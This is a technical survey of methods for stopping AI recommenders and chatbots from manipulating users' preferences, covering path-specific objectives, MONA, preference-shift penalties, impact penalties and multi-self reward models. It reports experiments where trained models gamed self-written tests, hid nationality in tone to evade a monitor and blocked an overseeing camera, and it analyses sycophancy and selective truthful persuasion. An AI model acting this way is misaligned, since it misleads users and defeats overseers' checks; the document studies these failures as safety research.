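Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news service with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Seeing an article makes users more interested in its topic, and users who like their recommendations visit more often. The recommenders learn to predict what users will click on. Population-based training made them more accurate, but it also made users' interests shift faster and further. This extra shift occurred only with recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that a recommender has to predict clicks fairly well before it can exploit the incentive to change users' interests.

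Context swapping had little effect on the shift in this simulation. As the copies of the news service develop, their users grow less alike, and recommendations that suit one copy's users may not suit another's. Krueger and colleagues consider the method inappropriate for such cases.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested the path-specific objective in the same simulation, with 100 random seeds and 2,000 steps per run. They treated users' interests as delicate and their loyalty to the service as robust, because winning loyalty through good recommendations is acceptable. They changed the score that population-based training used to select recommenders every 10 steps, calculating it as though users' interests had followed a default course.

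All three ways of estimating the course of users' interests slowed the drift in those interests compared with ordinary selection. The fixed-state version kept interests as they were at the start, the policy baseline used random recommendations, and the state baseline assumed that each user comes to like their favourite topic slightly more at every step. The policy baseline did marginally better than the other two. Accuracy remained about the same, loyalty changed as quickly as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping initially slowed the drift because it slowed learning, but it eventually made the recommenders more accurate and increased the drift.

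None of the methods stopped users' interests from drifting. Simulated users become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed their interests. Accurate recommendations change them faster because the same topics appear more often. The path-specific objective can remove only the part of the drift that comes from the system's incentive to change users' interests, and the simulation can't be used to estimate how large that part would be for real users.

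### Frozen preferences and decoupled approval

Some older methods are versions of the same idea. One rewards a recommender for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans considered this remedy hard to keep up to date. Everitt and colleagues proposed freezing the model, and Farquhar, Carey and Everitt classify the result as a path-specific objective with a fixed state.

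Uesato and colleagues proposed decoupled approval in 2020 for systems that could tamper with the feedback they receive. The system takes one action but gets feedback on another, sampled separately from the same policy. In the terms of the path-specific objective, this is a policy baseline that uses the system's own policy as the default.

Suppose a chatbot writes two replies, sends one to the user and later asks her to rate the other. If the first reply puts her in a generous mood, she rates the second one higher, and the first gains nothing from its effect on her. This separation, called decoupling, doesn't help if the second reply is itself flattering, because she has to read it to rate it.

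Both methods also depend on stability, the assumption that users' preferences won't change much unless the system is optimized to change them. A recommender with a frozen preference model can still make people more interested in a topic by showing it to them often. According to Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, earlier work on these methods had not acknowledged this assumption.

### Short horizons with an overseer's approval

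A system that cares only about immediate reward can't learn from it to do anything useful that pays off later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address this by adding an overseer's forecast. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In each state s, the system learns to choose the action a that maximises

r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a),

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Rewards from later steps don't enter the objective. By the path test, the system has a control incentive on its present state, reward and approval, but not on any later ones.

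The path-specific objective ignores later rewards only where they depend on changes to the delicate state. MONA ignores all later rewards and relies on an overseer to judge what will be useful later, so the designer doesn't have to list the delicate parts of a person. The overseer can also stop the system from recommending bait to a user who is already hooked, which the path-specific objective doesn't do. If the overseer takes 1.5 points off for bait, the system recommends useful items to that user instead. But if the overseer mistakenly adds a point for bait, bait scores 1.5 with a balanced user while a useful item scores 1, and the system hooks the user.

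Farquhar, Varma and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, none of which involved influencing a person. In each, an early action could make later rewards easier to get.

- A language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests that it had not written. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better.
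- A language model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided on them using only the rewritten text. In the artificial data, the correct decision always matched nationality and matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to describe the same finances more negatively for some nationalities and used the tone to make its decision, while a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. With MONA, it scored about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality.
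- In a grid world, an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it saw this happen. Agents with a long horizon learned to block the camera with one box so that they could score with both. The MONA agent did not.

This works only if the approval is a forecast. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with the result of letting a frozen copy of the decision-making model finish the task. This prevented the model from coordinating with its later self, but it soon learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen copy, and nationality affected the decisions again. The researchers describe this set-up as conceptually related to decoupled approval.

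This result limits who can provide approval for a chatbot. Suppose a user rates each reply a week later by how much she now values the conversations. Her rating depends on the replies' effects on her, so the system can earn approval by changing what she values. Having a separate overseer judge each reply in advance avoids this problem, but gives the system an incentive to make its replies look good to the overseer. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues accept that MONA leaves this incentive in place.

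*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) examines cases between pure forecasts and pure outcomes. It reproduces the camera experiment and adds several kinds of approval that the overseer learns from data. It warns that MONA's guarantees may weaken as approval depends more on outcomes, until the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

MONA also doesn't prevent manipulation within a single step, and Farquhar, Varma and colleagues give sycophancy as an example. So MONA alone would not have helped in the one-reply therapy-talk conversations that Williams and colleagues simulated. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues advise designers to make each step as large as they can still evaluate accurately. But if a whole conversation counted as one step, the system could use the first half to prepare the user for the second.

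Short horizons also have a drawback, because the system learns only the long-term strategies whose value the overseer can recognise. In 2016, AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. A system trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues considered MONA unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring first.

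### Can an indifferent system explain anything?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes raises a different objection in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. He considers the idea that an AI system should give people relevant information but not care what they end up wanting. He thinks this fits the ordinary notion of what counts as manipulation quite well, but rejects it because it would make the system bad at explaining things.

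Byrnes hopes that very capable AI systems will discover important and surprising truths, especially about AI safety, and explain them to us. A good explainer notices where people are confused, tries another approach and keeps going until they understand. This means planning how to change their beliefs. A system that doesn't care whether anyone understands it is likely to produce superficial or incomprehensible text. Making the system indifferent only to its effect on what people want doesn't solve this, since beliefs and desires are entangled.

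In the mathematics tutor example, drills earn the same rewards as useful items, and lessons earn the same rewards as bait. If the designer treats the student's understanding as delicate and fixes it at "cannot add fractions", the lesson scores 0.5 at every step and the drill scores 1, so the tutor will give her easy drills forever. Fixing her understanding removes the tutor's incentive to teach her along with its incentive to manipulate her.

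One fix is to treat the student's knowledge of fractions as robust and other things, such as her self-esteem, as delicate. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt acknowledge that deciding what counts as delicate is a difficult ethical choice, and that states such as beliefs are hard to observe. The choice may be manageable for a tutor with a fixed syllabus. But Byrnes is concerned with systems that explain ideas nobody has thought of before, and the designer of such a system can't list in advance which beliefs it is allowed to change.

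One commenter on Byrnes's post suggests allowing an AI system limited, mostly short-sighted influence on people's beliefs. A system that helps a company write rules for future AI systems could answer questions about the relevant considerations without planning how its answers will affect the final rules. If it thought a rule would turn out badly, it could openly leave a note with its reasons, but it should not frame the discussion to get a different result. The commenter concedes that such a system would explain things somewhat less well, but thinks its short-sighted answers would still help a great deal. The proposal resembles MONA, with each answer as one step.

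Another commenter proposes that the system should try to make people fully understand the evidence and arguments, whatever they then conclude. If someone understood an argument but dismissed it because of a prior bias, the system would not try to get around the bias. In terms of the path-specific objective, understanding would be robust and the conclusion delicate. This answers much of the objection, because the objective can reward good teaching without rewarding any particular conclusion.

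Understanding and belief are hard to separate when the subject is fractions, since a student who understands why ½ + ⅓ = ⅚ will also believe it. This does no harm, because the argument is sound. The separation matters more for questions on which people can understand the same arguments and still disagree. The system also needs a rule for choosing which evidence to explain. A man who doesn't want his sister to fly could make sure she fully understands every report of a recent plane crash, and she would still overestimate the danger. A system that was indifferent to her conclusion would have no incentive to select evidence this way, but it could still do so by accident, for instance because crash reports are easier to explain than accident statistics.

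## Limiting how far a user's preferences may move

A recommender that ignores its effect on the user can still change her preferences by accident, and once she prefers clickbait, it keeps recommending it. A designer can instead limit the change itself, usually by subtracting a penalty from the reward based on how far the user's state has moved. The result depends on the size of the penalty and the starting state the designer chooses for measuring that movement.

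### A penalty for every hooked step

In the recommender with two kinds of item, a single penalty of 4 for hooking the user was enough over five steps but not over ten. Suppose the recommender instead loses p points at every step it plays with a hooked user. If it starts with bait, the user is hooked for four of the five steps. Bait throughout then earns 8.5 − 4p and useful items earn 5, so bait is unprofitable if

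8.5 − 4p < 5, which means p > 3.5/4 = 0.875.

A policy can't get around the penalty p by waiting before it switches to bait. One useful item followed by four bait items earns 7.5 − 3p, which falls below 5 once p exceeds 0.833, and even smaller penalties are enough to deter longer delays.

Over n steps, bait earns 2n − 1.5 before the penalty, and the user is hooked for n − 1 of them. The penalty per hooked step must therefore exceed 1 − 0.5/(n − 1), which is 0.944 for ten steps and always below 1. A penalty of 1 works for any number of steps because it cancels the extra point from each hooked step, leaving bait behind by the half point lost on the first item.

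A larger penalty isn't always safer. If the penalty is above 2, the recommender loses points on every step with a hooked user, so it would gain by driving her away. This kind of penalty also doesn't improve what a hooked user sees, because it is the same for both items and bait still earns more.

The calculation assumes that the designer can observe the user's state and knows that being hooked is bad. Neither is true of most preferences.

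### Predicting shifts before deployment

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues developed a method for estimating preferences from behaviour and predicting how a new recommender would change them. They represent a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers u_t, and each item as a list x of the same length. The item's value to the user is u_t · x, the sum of the products of matching entries. If the first entry stands for sport and the second for politics, a pure sports item has a value of 0.9 to a user with preferences (0.9, 0.1), and a pure politics item has a value of 0.1.

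A platform sees only the items it offered and the one the user chose. To get from choices to preferences, the method assumes that the probability of choosing x is proportional to

P(s_t = x) · e^{β x·u_t},

where P(s_t = x) is how common the item is in the list on offer, and β is how consistently the user picks what she prefers. With equal numbers of sports and politics items, this user picks sport 69% of the time if β is 1 and 96% of the time if β is 4.

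A neural network then takes the record of past offers and choices and outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. The formula turns this distribution into a prediction of her next choice, and training adjusts the network until the predictions fit users' actual choices. Training therefore requires no data on the preferences themselves.

To predict the effect of an undeployed recommender, the designer has it produce a list for a recorded user and samples the user's choice from the network's prediction. The designer then adds this simulated choice to the user's record and repeats the cycle. Many such runs show how the new recommender would probably change users' preferences.

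The formula for choices may be wrong, and a platform can't check estimated preferences against real ones. In simulation, a moderately wrong formula did little damage. The network predicted choices less accurately as the formula became more wrong, and a platform can observe that drop in accuracy.

### Safe shifts

Carroll and colleagues don't try to define a bad change of preferences. They list some "safe shifts", meaning courses of development that they trust not to be particularly problematic, and treat large departures from them as suspect. They define the distance between the preferences u^π that develop under a policy π and a safe course u^safe as

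D = Σ_t E[x_t · u_t^π − x_t · u_t^safe],

where x_t is the item that the user chooses at time t under π. This is the value she gets from her chosen items, minus the value they would have had to her if her preferences had followed the safe course.

For example, preferences and items can be represented as arrows of length 1, with an item's value equal to the cosine of the angle between the arrows. If a recommender turns a user's preferences from 130° to 80° and shows her items at 80°, they are worth 1 to her now. They would have been worth cos 50°, or 0.64, if she had stayed at 130°, so the distance is 0.36 per step. If the recommender instead shows her items at 105°, halfway between, they are worth 0.91 under either set of preferences and the distance is zero, although her preferences have moved just as far. The measure therefore limits the change in preferences less directly than it limits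 how much a system can gain from that change. Carroll and colleagues note that other distances could replace it.

They use two safe courses. In one, the user keeps her initial preferences u₀. The other consists of "natural preference shifts", which they approximate by the preferences u^rnd that she would develop with a recommender that chooses at random. The training objective adds both to ordinary engagement:

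E[x_t · u_t^π + ν₁ x_t · u₀ + ν₂ x_t · u_t^rnd].

The experiments weight all three terms equally. Apart from a constant factor, this is the same as subtracting a third of each distance from engagement.

### What the penalty did in simulation

Each simulated user's preference was a direction, initially close to 130°. Users followed an economic model in which people partly choose their own preferences. They moved towards preferences they expected the recommender to satisfy more easily, while giving some weight to their current ones. Users chose most consistently when their preferences were around 80° and 270°, so a recommender could gain by moving them there. The network learned from 7,500 records of ten steps each.

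Carroll and colleagues compared recommenders that maximised their objective one step at a time with recommenders that used reinforcement learning to plan ahead. The table shows the total value of the items users chose, measured first by their actual preferences at the time and then by the preferences in each of the two safe courses.

| Recommender | Actual preferences | Initial preferences | Natural shifts | Sum |
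|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Planning ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One step, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Planning ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the recommender that planned ahead got the most engagement and drove users into one narrow range of preferences. The items they ended up choosing had no value under their initial preferences. The one-step recommender shifted preferences in the same way but less strongly, so a short horizon alone did not prevent the shift.

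The penalty largely solved this problem, but it reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, a loss of about 30%, although Carroll and colleagues describe it as slight. The distance from initial preferences became negative (5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93), which means the items suited the users' old preferences better than their current ones.

For these results, the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. A real platform would have to train and test them on the learned network, so Carroll and colleagues tried that too. On the true simulated users, the resulting recommenders that planned ahead scored a sum of 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. The network's estimates were 15.15 and 7.17, which correctly ranked the penalised recommender higher but more than doubled the harmful one's score. Measured by natural shifts, the harmful recommender's items had a true score of −1.83, but the network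 estimated 1.48. A rule that accepted any recommender with a positive estimated score on this measure would have accepted the harmful one.

Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a simulation that rewards manipulation, and they expect real people's preferences to change in more complicated ways. Their notion of preferences also accounts only for a user's choices in the moment, so a user who keeps scrolling but wishes she didn't would appear to prefer scrolling.

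### Initial preferences and natural shifts as baselines

A safeguard that measures change from a user's initial preferences counts every change against the system. If a friend teaches a user chess, the recommender can score better by continuing to show her what she liked before. Carroll and colleagues call this baseline very crude and don't want a system that tries to keep people as they are. They combine it with a baseline of natural shifts to hedge between different views of how to value a change.

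Natural shifts are meant to capture how a person's preferences would change if she knew all the available content and had full control over how they developed. Nobody has data on such people, so a random recommender serves as an approximation. It removes the influence of the system's choices, but the catalogue still affects users' preferences.

The recommender with two kinds of item shows how this can fail. A random recommender shows bait half the time, so it has hooked 97% of users after five steps, which makes getting hooked natural by this standard. The following table shows the value of five useful items and of five bait items under each of the three sets of preferences in the objective.

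| Preferences used | Five useful items | Five bait items |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | 5 | 8.5 |
| Initial (balanced) | 5 | 2.5 |
| Under random recommendations | 5 | 7.09 |
| Sum | 15 | 18.09 |

With equal weights, bait still scores higher under the penalised objective. Only the comparison with the user's initial preferences lowers its score, and that comparison would also lower the score of a friend's chess lessons. On a platform where much of the content is bait, natural shifts are a poor standard of safety.

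### What the person would value if the system did nothing

The AI safety researcher Max Harms proposed a baseline that doesn't depend on a catalogue. He compares a person's values under the AI system's policy π with what they would be under a "null policy" π₀, which does nothing. Since nobody knows exactly what the person will value, he compares probability distributions over her values V:

manipulation(π) = (1 + max(0, −empowerment(π))) / sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀)) − 1.

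Here sim measures how similar the distributions are, from 0 if they don't overlap to 1 if they are identical. One way to calculate it is e^{−KL}, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Empowerment is the increase in the person's power compared with the null policy, so the numerator rises above 1 only if the system makes her less powerful.

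Suppose a person has a 50% chance of coming to value liberty above equality if the system does nothing, and an 80% chance if it talks to her about the history of philosophy. The divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.19, which gives a similarity of 0.825. If she loses no power, the conversation gets a manipulation score of 1/0.825 − 1, or about 0.21. Propaganda that had the same effect on her values and took no power from her would get the same score.

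Steven Byrnes reports in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that Harms acknowledges that the measure discourages the system from helping people change in ways they would endorse on reflection. Harms gives the example of harmless talk about the history of philosophy. He offers the measure as a stopgap because he knows of no better formula.

Such a limit can also stop the system from protecting people. If an advertising campaign would turn someone into a gambler unless the system warned her, the warning moves her away from the baseline and counts as manipulation. If the advertisements did not reach her, the system could even lower its manipulation score by persuading her to gamble. Harms acknowledges this flaw. He adds that the owners of an AI system that did nothing would probably replace it. If the replacement would change the owners' values,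 the original system has a reason to make the same changes.

His partial remedy is to compare the policy with doing nothing for only the present moment. A person's values are much the same whether or not the system pauses for a minute, so the system can protect her from outside manipulation if she asks it to. However, because the comparison restarts every minute, it doesn't add up small changes. Over a year, a system could change her values a great deal while staying close to each moment's baseline.

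### Terminal values and plans

Byrnes thought Harms had understated the problem, because even plain facts can change what a person wants. Harms replied in the comments that his measure concerns terminal values, the things a user wants for their own sake, and not the user's plans for getting them. The system may tell a user that a shop is closed, which changes the user's plan to go there. It shouldn't make the user care more or less about pigs by telling intense stories about their suffering, unless the stories offset some other pressure on the user's values.

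Byrnes conceded that he might be overstating his objection. But he works on AI whose motivations would be loosely modelled on human ones, and he still can't use the measure there because he doesn't know how to give that kind of system a goal that depends on such an abstract distinction.

In the pig example, the result also depends on the model of the person's values. If the model represents her as caring about suffering in general but not knowing that pigs suffer, the stories correct a factual belief and change only her plans, so the measure would allow them. If the model includes a separate degree of concern for each species, the same stories change a terminal value, and the measure would penalise them. Her behaviour before she heard the stories might fit both models equally well.

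Harms later found a more serious error in another part of his proposal. The score his system would maximise multiplies the similarity of values by empowerment. He had defined power as the value of the outcome in one hypothetical case minus its value in another. In the first case, the person's actions express different values from those the system can otherwise observe in her. In the second, her actions express the same values that the system otherwise observes, as they usually do in real life.

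Because the formula subtracts the second case, a system that can tell the cases apart scores highest by obeying people in the first and making the world as bad as possible in the second. Dropping the subtracted term would remove this incentive, but the system might then gather power whenever its instructions were unclear. Harms recommends keeping the formula only as a warning, although he still considers corrigibility a promising aim. The error is unrelated to the baseline, so correcting it would not make the system more likely to discuss philosophy.

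### What the person would conclude after ideal reflection

Byrnes also considers a baseline that allows good advice: the conclusions that a copy of the user would reach with unlimited time to think in good circumstances. The system manipulates the user if it pushes her away from those conclusions, and counsels her if it pushes her towards them. A discussion of philosophy or a warning about gambling advertisements would then be fine if it helped her reach a view that she would eventually have reached alone.

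It is unclear whether such conclusions exist. Byrnes points out that a person with infinite time might go mad, and he asks how many people would end up with true beliefs. He also worries that a system built this way would not accept correction from the real person now, since it would defer to the imagined copy instead. He doesn't know how to train a system to have this goal.

Even if the copy's conclusions were well defined, the baseline would not account for the method of influence. Suppose a woman would give up gambling after long reflection, and a chatbot gets her to stop by inventing a story about a bankrupt neighbour. The lie moves her towards the copy's conclusion, so it counts as counsel under this definition. Using the copy as the standard also assumes an answer to a separate dispute about which version of a person should judge the influence.

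### General impact penalties

The baselines so far all require a model of what a person values. Some researchers instead penalise an AI system's impact on the world in general, hoping that this covers its impact on people. Turner and colleagues proposed one such method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), in 2020. Under AUP, an action counts as safe only if it hardly affects how well a broad set of other goals could be achieved.

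Aran Nayebi adapts AUP to systems with incomplete information in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. The designer chooses k auxiliary goals u₁ to u_k, each scoring a state of the world from 0 to 1. If b is the system's belief about the state of the world before it acts and b′ is its belief afterwards, the penalty is

(1/k) Σ_i |E_b[u_i] − E_b′[u_i]|.

Suppose the auxiliary goals are a working off-switch and a working power supply. Hooking a user affects neither, so the penalty is zero. If the designer adds "the user is balanced" as a third goal, the penalty for hooking her is 1/3. But this requires the designer to decide which state of the user to protect. And because the formula uses absolute values, helping a hooked user become balanced again also carries a penalty of 1/3.

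Byrnes doubts that impact penalties can distinguish good advice from manipulation. Changing someone's goals tends to have large effects, but good advice changes goals too. He also objects that attainable utility preservation (AUP) treats decisions as freely chosen, when they have causes that manipulation acts on. A user hooked on an app can still close it at any time, but she is harmed because she no longer takes the options she has.

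### A theorem about truthful, low-impact systems

Nayebi combines the AUP penalty with a requirement to be truthful and proves what a system with both would do. In the simplest version, the system sends the human a message, then waits for permission, acts without it or switches itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it act or switches it off. The system maximises a weighted sum of five terms. The weights below are invented but satisfy the theorem's conditions.

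| Term | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 otherwise | 10 |
| Switch access | minus any change in the chance that the off-switch works | 7 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | 6 |
| Low impact | minus the AUP penalty | 5 |
| Task reward | between −1 and 1 | 1 |

The weights have to be far enough apart that no gain on lower terms can make up for a violation of a higher one. Here, a lie loses 2 × 6 = 12 points and can gain at most 5 + 2 = 7 through lower impact and higher task reward. The low-impact weight also has to be large enough that the smallest possible AUP penalty, assumed here to be 0.5, outweighs any gain in task reward. Under these conditions, every optimal policy waits for permission, leaves the off-switch working, tells no lies and has no AUP penalty. It then pursues its task as well as it can.

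The proof assumes that the system's messages come from a finite formal language and that the truthfulness term checks each statement against the actual state of the world. A second theorem covers systems that have learned the five terms only approximately. If the learned score is never off by more than ε_m, and the system's policy falls short of the best possible score by at most ε_c, then the probability of a violation is at most C(ε_c + 4ε_m), where C depends on the weights. In the example, C is 3.2, so if both errors are 0.01 points, the bound is 16%. The limit on ε_m has to hold in every possible situation, and a low average error on test data doesn't guarantee that.

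The version for many rounds is weaker. Adjusting the weights is enough to meet the proof's conditions only if each round counts for less than a third as much as the one before. Otherwise the designer also has to cap the rewards. With such steep discounting, the recommender with two kinds of item would not earn more reward by hooking users, even without a safeguard. The bound on violations also grows quickly with the number of rounds. If each round counts for 0.3 times as much as the last, the bound for ten rounds is about 73,000 times the bound for one, so the errors would have to be extremely small for the bound to be useful.

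### Selective truth-telling

The truthfulness term requires every statement to be true, but it doesn't require the system to mention everything that matters. Nayebi acknowledges in the proof that a truthful message can omit crucial information, and relies on the low-impact term to prevent irreversible actions that the human hasn't explicitly approved. But that term covers only effects on the auxiliary goals. If several true messages have no such effect, the system chooses among them by maximising

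E[P(human says yes | message) · u_a + P(human says no | message) · u_o],

where u_a is the task reward if the action goes ahead and u_o is the reward if it doesn't.

Suppose a chatbot gets a task reward of 1 if a user agrees to a subscription and 0 if she doesn't. It can truthfully say either that most subscribers stay for years or that the price doubles after a month. Users agree 80% of the time after the first message and 20% of the time after the second. If neither message affects an auxiliary goal, the theorem's optimal policy sends the first and leaves out the price increase. The designer can prevent this by choosing auxiliary goals that leave only one acceptable message, but would then have to know in advance which message that should be.

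The theorem doesn't guarantee that the outcome is good for the human. A separate result does, but it also requires Carey and Everitt's conditions of caution and vigilance. To be vigilant, a user who would be better off without the subscription would have to realise that the chatbot mentions loyal subscribers because this gets more people to agree, and work out what it has probably left out. The result therefore assumes that she can see through a selective message, which a person misled by true statements fails to do.

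## Which version of a person should judge the influence

Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe a woman with health problems who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned in training that soothing people's health worries satisfies them more than encouraging good habits. It soothes her worries, and she goes back to eating badly. She is truly satisfied with this outcome, though it would have horrified her when she made the request. Whether the assistant served or manipulated her seems to depend on whether we ask her before or after it influenced her.

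### A decision model with several selves

Carroll, Foote and colleagues model such cases with a dynamic-reward MDP. An ordinary MDP has one reward function, while a dynamic-reward MDP has one for every cognitive state the person can be in. It consists of:

- a set S of states of the outside world and a set A of actions
- a set Θ of cognitive states
- a transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state together
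- a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for each θ in Θ

We can call a person in a particular cognitive state a "self". Each self can score any event, including events that happen while the person is in a different state. For example, a sober man can have a firm opinion about whether his friends should give him his car keys when he is drunk, and he may disagree with that opinion once he is drunk.

In the example of the recommender with two kinds of item, the user has a balanced self and a hooked self. Both give a useful item 1 point, but the balanced self gives bait 0.5 points and the hooked self gives it 2.

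| Who scores the five steps | Five useful items | Five bait items |
|---|---|---|
| The balanced self | 5 | 2.5 |
| The hooked self | 5 | 10 |
| Whichever self the user is at each step | 5 | 8.5 |

Carroll, Foote and colleagues call a model "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best for every self that can arise. The recommender is ambiguous because the balanced self prefers useful items and the hooked self prefers bait. Including the user's cognitive state in the state of an ordinary MDP with a single reward function doesn't remove the ambiguity. The most natural way to do this amounts to adopting the last row of the table.

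In their main example, a system can show a man conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first he gives 10 points to each step on which the system leaves him alone and −100 to each step on which it shows him a conspiracy theory, and he applies these scores even to steps on which he would be a believer. One exposure makes him a believer, and he then gives 100 points to further exposure and −100 to being left alone. If the system stops showing him conspiracy theories, he returns to his original state.

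### Eight ways to choose the judge

A designer has to decide which self's scores the system should maximise. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight objectives. In the table below, R_θ(t) is the score self θ gives the event at step t. The initial self is θ₀, the self at step t is θ_t, and the final self is θ_H. The policy π_noop never acts. In the recommender, showing useful items can replace inaction because it leaves the user unchanged.

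| Objective | What the system maximises | Best policy for a balanced user over five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | E[Σ_t R_{θ_t}(t)] | bait |
| Final reward | E[Σ_t R_{θ_H}(t)] | bait |
| Initial reward | E[Σ_t R_{θ₀}(t)] | useful items |
| Natural shifts reward | E[Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ under π_noop) · R_θ(t)] | useful items |
| Privileged reward | E[Σ_t R_{θ*}(t)], where the designer chooses θ* | depends on θ* |
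| Myopic reward | E[R_{θ_t}(t)], separately at each step | useful items |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, if the selves develop exactly as under π_noop | useful items |
| ParetoUD | No single sum: every self must rate the policy at least as highly as π_noop, and no other such policy may be better for one self and at least as good for the rest | useful items |

Most of these objectives protect a balanced user, but they give much less protection to a user who is already hooked when the system starts. She stays hooked whatever the system does, so her hooked self is the only one possible, and under seven of the eight objectives the system recommends bait. The exception is privileged reward with the balanced self as judge, under which it recommends useful items. It would also do so under ParetoUD if the designer added the balanced self to the list of judges, even though no policy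 can bring that self back.

### Scoring each moment as it happens

Recommenders that learn from clicks over a long session come closest to real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. In the conspiracy example, exposure at every step earns −100 + 4 × 100 = 300 over five steps, while leaving the man alone earns 50. Exposure earns more over any run of three or more steps.

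Carroll, Foote and colleagues also prove a more general result for simple models with two selves, no randomness and a permanent change from one self to the other. If some policy earns a higher average reward after the change than any policy can earn without it, the system will have an incentive to cause the change once the horizon is long enough. The recommender meets this condition because it earns 2 points per step from hooked users and 1 from balanced users.

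Maximizing real-time reward can favor influence even when a person's initial and influenced selves both prefer inaction. Suppose the initial self gives inaction 5 points per step and influence 0, while the influenced self gives inaction 25 and influence 20. Both prefer inaction by 5 points. Over five steps, inaction throughout earns 25 points, but influencing the person for four steps and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 20 + 20 + 25 = 85, because the influenced self scores both options higher.

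This assumes that a point from one self is worth as much as a point from another. If we halve the hooked self's scores, so that bait is worth 1 and a useful item 0.5, the hooked self still values bait twice as much. But showing bait throughout now earns 0.5 + 4 × 1 = 4.5, less than the 5 earned by showing useful items. The user's choices while hooked don't reveal which scale is right. Asking people how strong their preferences are may not settle it either. A man who fears becoming a conspiracy theorist could exaggerate his dislike to prevent the change, and his later self could exaggerate in return.

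A system that maximizes myopic reward counts only the present step, so it does not try to influence the man in the conspiracy example. It does worse with clickbait that users enjoy immediately but that later makes them distrust the recommender, because it ignores the later loss of trust. A system that plans further ahead avoids such clickbait until the last step, when losing trust can no longer reduce its reward.

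It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. In 2016, YouTube chose videos by their predicted effect on the length of the whole session. Suppose a developer repeatedly retrains such a predictor on sessions the system itself has produced. Carroll, Foote and colleagues show that if the predictions are accurate enough, the system ends up with the same policy that long-term planning would have found. They add that real recommenders are messier.

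### Approval after the fact

Under final reward, the person judges everything at the end. The usual argument is that people understand their own interests better in hindsight. A student who hated her fractions lessons may later be glad she had them. But the woman with the health problems is also glad, and final reward gives the system no reason to treat the two cases differently.

The incentive to change people is even stronger than under real-time reward because the initial self's objections don't count at all. In the recommender, bait is the best policy even with only one step. A user who receives a useful item stays balanced and gives it 1 point, while a user who receives bait becomes hooked and gives it 2. In the conspiracy example, exposure is also the best policy with only one step.

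Standard chatbot training on human ratings resembles final reward because raters compare replies after reading them. A reply can therefore get a higher rating through flattery, an authoritative tone or omitted information. Often the rater is not the person in the conversation. The direct incentive is then to influence the rater, but a reply that does so may also mislead a user.

### Keeping an earlier judge

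If a person's initial self judges everything, changing her preferences later can't by itself raise the score. A developer would approximate this by learning a user's preferences once and then training a chatbot to satisfy them over long conversations. If the user starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage those patterns even if she would have come to question them later.

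Carroll, Foote and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". If the man in the conspiracy example starts out as a believer and then happens to lose interest, the system will draw him back in. Asking him again from time to time doesn't necessarily help, because as long as he is a believer he will ask for more conspiracy theories.

A system that optimizes initial reward can also change the self it uses as judge. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. The system encourages him to become one, as his initial self wants, and he turns out to hate the life. His new self scores that life at −10 per step, but the system keeps encouraging him because it counts only his initial self's scores.

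Natural shifts reward is meant to avoid lock-in by judging the influence from the perspective of the selves the person would have become without the system. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues and Farquhar, Carey and Everitt propose similar safeguards. Natural shifts reward has the usual difficulties of choosing a baseline. It also fails in the poet's case, because he would have kept his ambition without the system.

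A designer can instead judge influence by the preferences of a self that may never exist. Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that AI systems should follow what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. This approach works only as well as the designer's choice of self, and, as with the mathematics tutor, the designer can't make that choice from the numbers in the model alone. Carroll, Foote and colleagues use the same numbers for their conspiracy example and for a story about a woman lying tired on her sofa. She doesn't want an AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she has more energy she wants nudges, even for times when she is tired.

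### Policies that every self accepts

Constrained real-time reward effectively bans influence, which usually leaves inaction as the only option. ParetoUD is less strict because it allows influence that every self rates at least as highly as inaction. For example, someone may be stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but both prefer either one to remaining stuck, so the system may encourage either choice.

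Such agreement is rare. In the conspiracy example, the initial self objects to any exposure, so ParetoUD permits only inaction. It also prevents the AI trainer from nudging the tired woman, even though many people would want the trainer to do so.

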